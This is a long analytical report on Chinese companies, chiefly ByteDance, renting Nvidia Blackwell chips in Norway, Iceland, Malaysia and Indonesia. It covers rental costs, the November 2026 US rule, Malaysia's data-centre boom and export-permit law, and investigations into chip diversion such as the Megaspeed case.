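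Even for Tencent, then, the division is not strict, and it is probably looser still for ByteDance, which has a large business outside China. The Journal said ByteDance would use the Malaysian chips both for research and development and to meet demand from customers worldwide. ByteDance has reason to run models abroad as well as train them there, to serve TikTok's users and customers of its overseas AI products. It probably does much of its most demanding training abroad and much of its inference in the region where the users are.

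### Norway, Iceland and Indonesia

The best-documented of ByteDance's offshore rentals is in Glomfjord, Norway, where the British neocloud Nscale has a data centre. Documents for Nscale's planned share listing in New York include a $105 million loan agreement that finances 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at the site and names a cloud services contract with a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd. The parties first signed the loan in June 2025, according to *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026).

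Neither the loan agreement nor the prospectus mentions ByteDance. In September 2026, the *Financial Times* identified Spring as a ByteDance subsidiary. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, about $24 million out of $33 million. The chips, the contract and the loan are therefore on the public record, but the connection to ByteDance depends on the newspaper's reporting. For Malaysia, even the claim that a contract exists depends on unnamed sources.

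Spring's Singapore address did not exempt it from the headquarters test, but it could use the B200s because Nscale owned them.

Nscale's loan may also show how Aolani could have raised money. It comes to about $45,600 per chip, slightly more than Indosat reportedly paid per chip for complete racks in Indonesia. If Nscale paid a similar price, its lenders covered nearly all of the hardware cost. The agreement included a contract with a ByteDance subsidiary. But Aolani would have needed more than 20 times as much money.

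Nscale's largest customer provided 52% of its $140.6 million revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $73 million. Dina notes that the prospectus does not name this customer either. If the customer was still ByteDance, it must have been renting more than the 2,304 chips in the loan agreement. Otherwise it would have paid over $7 an hour for each chip, well above SemiAnalysis's retail estimate of $4.00.

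On 1 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Nscale had agreed leases worth about $3 billion with Chinese companies, including ByteDance and Tencent. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports that ByteDance's leases cover capacity in Iceland and Norway, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia-backed Nscale struck secret $3 billion deals with Chinese companies Tencent, ByteDance* (2026) reports that ByteDance was already using both sites. Tencent planned to rent about 6,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in Indonesia. Nscale had also discussed a lease with Alibaba, but they had not reached a final agreement.

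AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026) notes that the $3 billion figure comes from unnamed sources. The figure combines agreements at different stages, and the accounts do not give ByteDance's share. It is also small compared with Nscale's total of $103.4 billion in contracts, about 85% of it from Microsoft and Anthropic. ByteDance still mattered to Nscale because it was paying for chips that were already running, while most of the contracted business had yet to begin. Only about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips in Nscale's contracts were active at the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026).

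ByteDance also reportedly planned to use more than 7,000 B200 chips in Indonesia, about a fifth of the number planned for Malaysia. In both countries, the reported plan is not evidence that anyone installed the chips.

| Location | Owner or operator | Reported capacity for ByteDance | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Aolani | About 36,000 B200s, planned | The Journal's unnamed sources |
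| Indonesia | Not identified here | More than 7,000 B200s, planned | Press reports |
| Glomfjord, Norway | Nscale | 2,304 B200s | Loan agreement; *Financial Times* for the link to ByteDance |
| Iceland | Nscale | Number of chips not public | *Financial Times* |

The three known numbers add up to about 45,000 chips, roughly 80% of them in Malaysia, so losing the Malaysian cluster would matter much more than losing the Norwegian one. But the list is probably far from complete, because Everlyn and colleagues say that large Chinese internet companies together rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers.

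### Buying chips or building abroad

Buying H200s would be the simplest alternative to renting chips if both governments allowed the sale. ByteDance would own the chips and could put them close to its Chinese users and engineers. But it would need about 91,000 H200s to match the computing speed of 36,000 B200s, and more buildings and electricity to run them. By November 2026 this option had largely disappeared. Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

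ByteDance can buy Chinese chips with Beijing's approval, and US regulators can't cut off its access to those already installed in China, but they are slower than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. When Huawei announced its Ascend 950 chip in September 2025, it gave a speed of 1 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, a fifth of the B200's. Matching one B200 on paper would take five of them, so training software would have to split the work among five times as many chips. Huawei would also have to make enough of them, and Everlyn and colleagues describe chip supply in China as constrained.

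ByteDance would have more control over a data centre it built or leased abroad, but the headquarters test would still stop it from buying B200s to put there. Such a data centre is more useful for ordinary servers, storage and chips below the US limits.

Chinese companies are nevertheless expanding abroad in this way. Everlyn and colleagues expect the overseas data centre capacity leased by the largest ones to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4,000 megawatts. That forecast excludes GPUs they rent from Western clouds. ByteDance's new loan could pay for some of this expansion. Darth Sahara (2026), in *ByteDance заняла $29,6 млрд одним кредитом*, says the loan is for AI projects and data centres in South-East Asia, but Bloomberg's sources said it was mainly for general corporate spending.

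Renting was therefore the only lawful way for ByteDance to use large numbers of Blackwell chips.

### What renting costs

Tencent agreed to pay Oracle about $7 billion to lease 100,000 chips over five years, which gives some idea of the price a large Chinese customer can get. If all the chips are available throughout, the price is about $1.60 per chip per hour, much less than SemiAnalysis's retail estimate of $4.00 for an NVL72 chip.

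ByteDance probably could not rent Blackwell chips from Aolani at Tencent's price of $1.60 per chip per hour. At that rate, 36,000 chips would bring in $2.5 billion over five years, which would only just cover the reported price of the hardware and leave nothing for electricity, staff or interest. Tencent's price may be so low because some of its chips are older models, or because Oracle will supply them in stages.

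The Norwegian contract suggests a higher price. If Spring's $24 million paid only for the 2,304 chips, and they were running from the start of July 2025, the rate was about $2.36 per chip per hour, or more if they started later. At $2.36, the Malaysian cluster would cost about $740 million a year.

When ByteDance rents computing power, it also pays for the provider's borrowing. According to 丁, the interest on ByteDance's own loan starts at 0.68 percentage points above a benchmark US rate, one of the lowest margins for a Chinese technology company. A young neocloud would almost certainly pay more, and would have to pass the difference on in the rent. ByteDance could reduce that cost by paying in advance, but then it would lose more if the provider failed or the law changed. Tencent is paying about 30% of the Oracle contract upfront, or $2.1 billion. According to Dina, Tencent's cash flow turned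 negative in the second quarter of 2026, which its chief financial officer attributed to AI infrastructure and prepayments for computing.

How long it takes to move training data abroad depends mostly on the type of data. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could move in about 13 hours. Ten million hours of video at one gigabyte per hour would take three months on the same connection, so training a model like Seedance abroad requires much faster links or video already stored outside China. Chinese law also restricts sending personal data abroad, which makes it harder to train there on Doubao users' conversations.

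Distance itself is a minor problem. A signal in an optical fibre takes about 43 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur and back, too little for a chatbot user to notice or for an engineer supervising a training run to mind.

A customer also depends on the provider to build on time. EconoTimes reports that Nscale's Glomfjord site was six months behind schedule in October 2026, although ByteDance's chips there had been earning revenue since the previous year. The greatest risk was always that the US government would stop the rentals, because a customer that loses access has no machines to keep using or sell.

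### The rush for capacity in autumn 2026

Chinese companies had some warning that renting Nvidia chips abroad might become harder. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was studying the practice in August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a powerful model from the Chinese company Moonshot, drew attention to it. News of Nvidia's 51% quota for non-Chinese business at its cloud partners followed in early November. Downing (2026) concluded in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that both renting abroad and buying chips that complied with US rules were becoming harder.

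*The New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips, had helped Chinese companies get around US export controls.

On 12 November three unnamed people told Reuters about the reaction in China, in *Exclusive-Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). They said some companies had contacted data centre operators about reserving Nvidia chips outside China. A major Chinese cloud provider, which they would not identify, had also discussed whether to secure capacity. Smaller AI developers were considering approaching large providers in South-East Asia.

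"Rush" may be too strong a word, since the sources described enquiries and internal discussions but no signed contracts. They did not name ByteDance. There was more activity on China's grey market, where two of the sources said traders had begun stockpiling restricted Nvidia chips in case the US also cracked down on smuggling. Downing had reported three days earlier that the black-market price of a B300 rack had risen to $2.8 million.

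The companies were mainly worried about the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed by 369 votes to 22 in January but still needed the Senate's approval. They may have expected months to prepare. But BIS used its existing powers, and its rule took effect on 19 November, a week after the Reuters story. Anyone who had only begun to negotiate a large lease had almost no time to complete it.

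Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that everyone in China would have less advanced computing power, regardless of when they had begun leasing it abroad. He expected delays in training Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data centre plans outside China, according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

In October the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had estimated that chips in overseas data centres could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Lau said Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the long run, and that these were improving quickly. ByteDance is privately owned and does not hold public earnings calls, so less is known about how the rule changed its training plans.

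## Malaysia as a host for Chinese companies' AI computing

ByteDance is one of many Chinese customers for Malaysian data centres. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1,400 megawatts (MW) of capacity serves the Chinese market, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The estimate is rough, but the government probably has no better figure because Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users. The estimate presumably also includes data centres that run social media and shopping apps, so it does not give the Chinese share of restricted AI chips.

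The cluster the Journal described would take up 60 to 67 MW, which is 4–5% of the national total and nearly a tenth of the Chinese half.

### Why the data centres are in Johor

The industry is centred in Johor, the southernmost state on the Malay Peninsula, across a narrow strait from Singapore. Singapore was the region's main hub, but it has little spare land or electricity. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and has allowed only a limited number since 2022. Johor drew $35 billion of investment after the moratorium, according to Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026).

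Johor has about 26 times as much land as Singapore, so developers have room to build large sites there, and they can still use Singapore's international undersea cables. The extra distance hardly matters, since 50 kilometres of optical fibre adds about half a millisecond to a signal's round trip.

Malaysia also offers tax breaks for data centre investment. In January 2025 it agreed with Singapore to create a special economic zone in Johor. Companies there in certain fields, including some kinds of AI work, can pay 5% corporate tax for up to 15 years instead of the usual 24%.

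Electricity is cheaper in Johor than in Singapore, but the price matters less to a tenant like ByteDance than how soon it can connect to the grid. At an assumed 12 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run the reported cluster and its cooling at peak demand all year would cost $90 million to $100 million, less than a tenth of the estimated retail rent for the chips.

### Capacity built and planned

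Malaysia's planned data centre capacity is many times larger than what it has built. In early November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said there were 117 data centres with a combined maximum electricity demand of about 23,500 MW, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). These figures cover approved projects, some of which are still under construction, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

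The 23,500 MW is nearly 17 times the industry's figure for current capacity and close to Everlyn and colleagues' estimate for all data centres in China. It also exceeds Peninsular Malaysia's peak electricity demand in 2024, which was about 20,000 MW, so the projects could not all run at full power without a very large expansion of the grid.

Some of the demand for electricity may never appear. A former manager of a Malaysian data centre project told Mustaffa that operators may reserve far more electricity than they need at first, to fix the price early, and set aside half of it for Chinese clients. The possible profit can outweigh the penalty for not using the power. Xinhua reported that Aolani plans up to 580 MW, which is about 40% of the country's current capacity. Most of these plans rest on letters of intent.

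Investment approvals have grown even faster than the buildings:

| Period | Approved data centre investment | Share of all approved investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RM1.25 billion | 0.4% |
| January–June 2026 | RM95.8 billion | 43.9% |
| January–September 2026 | RM123.5 billion (about $30 billion) | 35.2% |

If the two figures for 2026 count the same kinds of project, approvals fell to RM27.7 billion in the third quarter, from an average of nearly RM48 billion a quarter in the first half of the year. That would mean approvals had slowed before the US government announced its new rule in November, although one or two very large projects can change a quarter's total.

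In October, the Singapore developer DayOne borrowed another RM15 billion from seven banks for data centers in Johor, according to *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion* (Hsiao, 2026). This doubled its financing there to RM30 billion, or about $7.3 billion.

### Electricity and water

*Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects data centres to account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035. Malaysia revised its electricity tariffs in July 2025, and very large users such as data centres faced higher bills. But at the same assumed price, a 10% increase would add only about $10 million a year to the cost of the reported cluster. Higher electricity prices alone are therefore unlikely to deter tenants who pay more than a billion dollars a year for chips.

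Johor has rationed water more directly. Many data centres cool their equipment by evaporating water, and the 19 operating in the state asked for 73.1 million litres of treated water a day. The state approved 21.3 million, or 29% of the request. EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026) reports that the centres use this amount, which is 1.05% of the state's treated water output. Berita Harian's *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus* (2026) describes it as the approved supply, so actual consumption could be lower.

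State officials blame drought and El Niño for falling reservoir levels. The figures support this explanation for the state as a whole, since even the data centres' full request for water would have been only 3.6% of the state's output. But a statewide average can hide shortages near a large site, and this one covers only the centres already operating.

Residents' protests in 2026 over a complex at Johor's southern tip were the first of their kind in Malaysia, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). Berita Harian's *Kesejahteraan penduduk Johor tidak dikorbankan demi pelaburan* (2026) reports that in late November the state's chief minister, Onn Hafiz Ghazi, said Johor would not sacrifice residents' welfare to attract investment.

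The state controls land, so it can block a project that has federal support. In 2024 it set up a committee to vet data centre applications, which turned down nearly 30% of them in its first months. The federal government regulates electricity and handles most tax incentives, and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim says it has imposed strict environmental conditions on data centres. None of these checks depends on whether the computing customer is Chinese.

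### The July 2025 permit for AI chips

Malaysia introduced its main rule on AI chips after *The Wall Street Journal* reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to the country with hard drives full of training data. The engineers planned to build AI models there on Nvidia chips and take the models home. The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025).

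A month later MITI announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or sending them through it to another country, would need a permit, effective immediately. In the statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), MITI also told companies to follow the international obligations that apply to them, to avoid secondary sanctions (penalties that one country imposes on foreign companies for dealing with its targets).

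MITI relied on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for unlisted items, rather than adding the chips to Malaysia's regular list of controlled goods. The section requires exporters to notify the government at least 30 days before shipping an item if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect that it will be used for a "restricted activity".

The legal text seems narrower than the announcement. The Act defines a restricted activity as work on weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealings with people who do such work. The law firm Rahmat Lim concludes in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that, on a plain reading, an exporter with no reason to suspect such a use does not have to give notice. An exporter shipping B200s from Johor to an ordinary Chinese internet company could make that argument, although MITI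 had said that all exports needed a permit. In August 2025 the firm did not know which reading MITI would enforce.

The text is broader in another respect, because it covers advanced chips from any country. A company that knowingly breaks section 12 faces a fine of up to RM20 million (about $4.9 million), roughly the reported price of one of Aolani's 500 racks. An individual faces a fine of up to RM10 million, up to ten years in prison, or both.

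For the ByteDance plan, the main limitation is that the permit covers moving hardware out of Malaysia or through it:

| Activity | Does the July 2025 measure require a permit? |
|---|---|
| Importing AI chips for use in Malaysia | No |
| Renting computing time to a foreign company | No |
| Sending a trained AI model abroad | No, the measure lists hardware and security products |
| Exporting chips or sending them through Malaysia | Yes according to MITI, but possibly only for suspected weapons uses under the Act |

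Aolani could therefore import the racks and rent them to ByteDance without a Malaysian chip permit. It would need to consider one only if it later moved the hardware abroad.

On 12 November 2026 Johari said Malaysia was considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres, including their use of high-performance chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Officials could learn who was using the chips under such a law, but it would not necessarily restrict renting them to Chinese companies.

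### The trade agreement with the United States

Malaysia promised to go further in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, which Anwar and President Trump signed on 26 October 2025. Under Article 5.2, Malaysia would align its rules with all unilateral US export controls and keep Malaysian companies from undermining them. It would also cooperate with the aim of restricting its nationals' dealings with organisations on the Entity List. In return, the United States could take Malaysia's cooperation into account when applying its own export controls. The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) has the full text.

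MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) gave Malaysians a milder account, saying that Article 5.2 only provides for cooperation and that Malaysian law would govern how the country carried it out. The agreement does say that Malaysia would act through its "domestic regulatory process", so American rules would not automatically become Malaysian law. But MITI's answer omits the much stronger promise to align with all US controls.

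Even full compliance with Article 5.2 would not have required Malaysia to stop the ByteDance plan in March 2026, because US controls did not restrict the rental at the time. The controls have restricted large rentals since 19 November, so to align with them Malaysia would probably have to limit what its data centres could offer Chinese customers.

The agreement might also make it harder for Malaysia to require licences for AI chip imports. Under Article 2.1, Malaysia may not use import licences in a way that restricts American goods. If officials have discretion to refuse a licence, they may use that discretion only to administer an underlying measure. Malaysia could probably satisfy this condition by passing a chip control law first.

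There is no public sign that the agreement took effect. It would do so 60 days after the two governments notified each other in writing that they had completed their legal procedures, unless they agreed on another date. According to Fulcrum, Malaysia had not ratified the agreement after a domestic backlash over its uneven terms and effect on sovereignty.

On 20 February 2026, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs at the centre of the deal. Johari said in March that the agreement was "null and void", according to AMCHAM Malaysia's *US-Malaysia ART now void after Supreme Court ruling against Trump tariffs*. But RANE (2026) noted that neither government had given formal written notice of termination, and that termination takes effect only 180 days after notice.

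In November, the US Trade Representative proposed extra tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods over excess production capacity. The office was considering up to 25% if it found the consultations and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Johari replied that total tariffs should not exceed the 19% in the agreement.

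Only a 10% tariff related to forced labour was in effect at the time. Adding the proposed 18% would bring the total to 28%, Johari said in The Star's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%* (2026). Washington could consider export controls, among other commitments, when it sets the final rate, which is due in the first quarter of 2027. However, the proposed tariff is not a penalty for hosting Chinese companies.

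### Official reactions in Malaysia

No Malaysian minister or agency is known to have commented publicly on the ByteDance plan itself. Officials might not have known about it before the Journal's story, since Aolani did not have to tell them who its customer was.

The Malaysian government's position on Megaspeed changed within days in November 2026. On 10 November Johari said that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later MITI said it had not cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix, and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips from Malaysia. Anwar said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of the country, but promised to cooperate with Singapore and the United States.

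BIS announced its new rule on 15 November. It named Malaysia among five countries with an elevated risk of diversion but did not publish evidence for each country, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Johari responded that data centre operators should comply. Malaysia would notify all 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements. The minister did not publicly reject the rule, but asked for clarification on licences and on services that data centres provide to third parties. The question about third-party services directly concerns arrangements like Aolani's.

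The government acted more firmly after BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 24 November. MITI told the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA), the federal investment agency, to notify data centres that they should not host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. This instruction goes further than an Entity List entry usually does, because it also covers space and services. It is close to what Malaysia promised in Article 5.2, even though its trade minister had called the agreement void.

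The instruction could affect Malaysian landlords. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL. ByteDance and Aolani are not on the list of seven, so the instruction does not apply to them. It is unclear whether an operator that ignored the instruction would break any Malaysian law.

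### The economic case for and against Chinese tenants

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's report on the US rule. Chinese demand helps developers fill their data centres. Builders, landowners and the electricity company earn money whether or not the customer is Chinese.

However, much of the money soon leaves Malaysia. Most of the reported $2.5 billion for Aolani's hardware would pay for imported servers, and the rent would go to a company headquartered in Singapore. Still, importing American equipment had some diplomatic value for Malaysia. The joint statement the two countries made when they signed the trade agreement, published by MITI, listed an estimated $150 billion in purchases of semiconductors, aerospace components and data centre equipment.

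Data centres create few permanent jobs for their cost, because they need few staff once they are running. Construction employs more people, but only until the building is finished. MIDA's figure of RM123.5 billion for the first nine months of 2026 covers 86 projects. If each employed 200 people permanently, which is generous for many sites, the investment would come to about RM7.2 million ($1.8 million) per job.

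The tax Malaysia collects depends on the operator's incentives. An operator with $100 million of taxable profit would owe $24 million at the standard rate, but only $5 million if it qualified for the lowest rate in the Johor zone. ByteDance would make most of its profit from the resulting AI products outside Malaysia.

The risk of relying on Chinese tenants became clear in November. YTL Power, which includes YTL's data centre business, lost RM5.5 billion of its market value in less than a week as investors tried to gauge its exposure to Megaspeed. Shares in MN Holdings, also in the sector, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026). Bankers told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for upcoming data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months.

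The former project manager guessed that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia might never materialise. Others in the industry expected data centres with established customers and a wider range of services to do better. Samuel Tan, a property consultant, told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective but had not left.

Malaysia's wider economy also gives it a strong reason to stay on good terms with Washington. American companies accounted for about RM60 billion of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about RM38 billion from China. The United States was also Malaysia's largest export market in 2024, buying RM198.7 billion of goods. If a tariff applied to all of those goods and trade stayed the same, raising the rate from the 19% in the agreement to a possible 28% would cost importers nearly RM18 billion more a year.

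Turning away Chinese tenants would not remove the risk entirely, because the new US rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia for many other customers. Data centre companies say demand still exceeds supply, but one investment banker told Teoh that they cannot sell computing power if the chips do not arrive.

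## Whether the chips stay where they are installed

Offshore rental is different from diversion, which is moving chips to a place or user the export rules do not allow. Even when ByteDance could lawfully rent B200s in Malaysia, anyone who shipped them to China without a licence would have broken US law.

Nobody appears to have publicly accused Aolani of diversion. The Journal described a rental, and ByteDance had little reason to want the racks moved while it could lawfully use them from Beijing.

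This would be hard for an outsider to check, though. Customs records can show servers entering Malaysia, but not whether they are still there a year later. The companies that sold the chips may not know either. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. A foreign company that diverts them is liable under US rules, but American officials may need a foreign government's help to see the company's records or visit its buildings.

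### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, another Singapore neocloud, shows how hard it is to tell rental from diversion from the outside. Like Aolani, it calls itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner, runs Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and reportedly bought servers from Aivres. But it is far larger. According to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, nearly twice the reported cost of the cluster for ByteDance.

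Megaspeed was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name after a change of owner in March 2023. Free Malaysia Today (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report, says Nvidia approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation. Nvidia could not have learned in four days how the company would look after its chips, so its approval of a cloud partner is weak evidence of where the chips end up.

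The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The Commerce and Justice departments gave this account in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that also confirmed a criminal investigation, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). American and Singaporean officials also carried out an on-site inspection in June 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Neither government is known to have published the findings.

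On 23 November 2026, during a leadership crisis at Nvidia, BIS filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. One of the six, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba and had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix. Nvidia had halted sales 17 months earlier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said four departments had wanted the listing for months, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Megaspeed*.

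BIS said its reason was the "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips. Bot Mutiny points out that BIS did not allege that any diversion had occurred. BIS can list a company on the basis of risk alone. After about two years of investigation, the US government is not known to have charged Megaspeed with a crime.

Megaspeed said on 12 November that it takes its export control obligations "extremely seriously" and has cooperated with the US authorities. It has hired an American law firm to count all its GPUs and check its compliance. A full count could largely establish whether the chips have stayed where they were installed, if investigators could compare the serial numbers with suppliers' records. But the law firm works for Megaspeed, and no results are known.

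### A Blackwell rack in Shanghai

On 27 November Bloomberg reported, citing loan documents, that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed and its founder, Alice Huang. One, Shanghai Shuoyao, borrowed 96 million yuan ($14 million) and pledged hardware that included a GB300 NVL72 rack, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The other, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it took out a loan in late 2025.

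Bloomberg's reporters looked up the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it. Gigabyte declined to say who first bought it, and it is unclear how the rack reached China. Shuoyao described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation" (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*).

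This is good evidence that Blackwell chips reached China, because the serial number belongs to a real rack and a lender has reason to check that its collateral exists. The loan is surprisingly large for one rack, at nearly three times the $5 million apiece implied by the Journal's figures for Malaysia. Shuoyao may have pledged other equipment too, or such racks may be worth far more in China. The evidence against Megaspeed is much weaker, because nobody has shown that it ever owned the rack. Gigabyte's sales records could show who bought it.

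Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once claimed that these systems were too big to smuggle. A GB300 rack is about 2 metres tall and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, but the Shanghai documents suggest that a single rack can be smuggled despite its size. Aolani's 500 racks would weigh roughly 750 tonnes, so anyone moving all of them would probably be noticed, but a few racks or some of the parts inside them would be easier to move.

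GameBusiness.jp's *NVIDIA Blackwell搭載AIラックが中国データセンターに設置。アリス・フアン氏に関連する企業* (2026) links Nvidia's reported halt to server shipments to South-East Asia to suspicions of diversion.

### Criminal cases in Singapore and checks in Malaysia

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Its prosecutors have relied on fraud law instead. They need to prove that a buyer lied to a supplier, for example about who would use the servers, but not that the servers went to China.

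Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip-off. The case concerns servers from Dell and Supermicro that went to companies in Singapore and then on to Malaysia. In March 2025 the home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said investigators were still checking whether Malaysia was the final destination, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025).

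By July 2026 the case covered four people and four companies. Prosecutors say officers of the Aperia group falsely told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) also describes charges involving a company called Luxuriate Your Life. Its controller allegedly told Supermicro that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others.

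An honest neocloud would describe its business the same way. If the charge is true, a supplier can't rely on a customer's promise to rent out the servers, because a customer planning to pass them on could make the same promise.

In November the Singapore Police Force charged a fifth person and two more companies, according to its *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026). This is presumably the case described in Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, which concerns purchases of 917 servers. If each server has eight chips, they would hold about 7,300 in total, a fifth of the number planned for ByteDance. The article says only that the servers may contain Nvidia chips, though its headline calls them "smuggled".

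Singapore's police and customs have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. A year later, the police found insufficient evidence of an offence by Alice Huang, its former chief executive, but concluded that she had knowingly played down her role in the company. Koh (2026), in *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*, reports that Singapore asked for information on Supermicro in 2025 and received little. Investigators may therefore have lacked evidence partly because they could not get the records. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation.

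Malaysia's trade ministry is checking for re-exports. It says that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and uses them in rented data centres, and that officials have visited those sites as part of routine monitoring (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*). Such visits can confirm that servers are present, but to find out whether any are missing, officials would also have to compare serial numbers with import records. The ministry is not known to have said that they did so.

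### What C4ADS found in public records

C4ADS (2026), the Washington nonprofit that later worked with CBS, searched Chinese government records, South-East Asian trade data and corporate records for evidence of diverted Nvidia chips. It found 50 shipments of restricted chips that went through Vietnam, India or Malaysia to Hong Kong or mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than the reported price of three of Aolani's racks.

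It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. The chips were part of much larger contracts, which went through companies without the expected credentials.

C4ADS says its figures almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents and searched only six months of government records. This is surely right, since a competent smuggler would not declare restricted chips on a customs form. The study therefore can't show how much larger the real trade is.

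In the study's third part, C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a complicated set of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Under the headquarters test, such ties could affect whether Megaspeed could lawfully buy the chips, but they don't show that it moved any. C4ADS repeats the $4.6 billion import figure from earlier news reports, so the study does not independently confirm it. The study's published summary does not mention Aolani.

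### How inspectors could check 500 racks

Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls depend on somebody being able to detect diversion through third countries, but provide no way to detect it. Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that governments or companies could put into practice within about a year.

**Site inspections.** Inspectors would need a list of the serial numbers that should be in the building. BIS has export filings, but these record what companies shipped, not what is on site today. Counting 500 racks would be quick, and missing racks would leave obvious gaps. Fake equipment would be harder to spot. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that three men connected with Supermicro had used non-working replicas to deceive inspectors after the real servers had gone to China.

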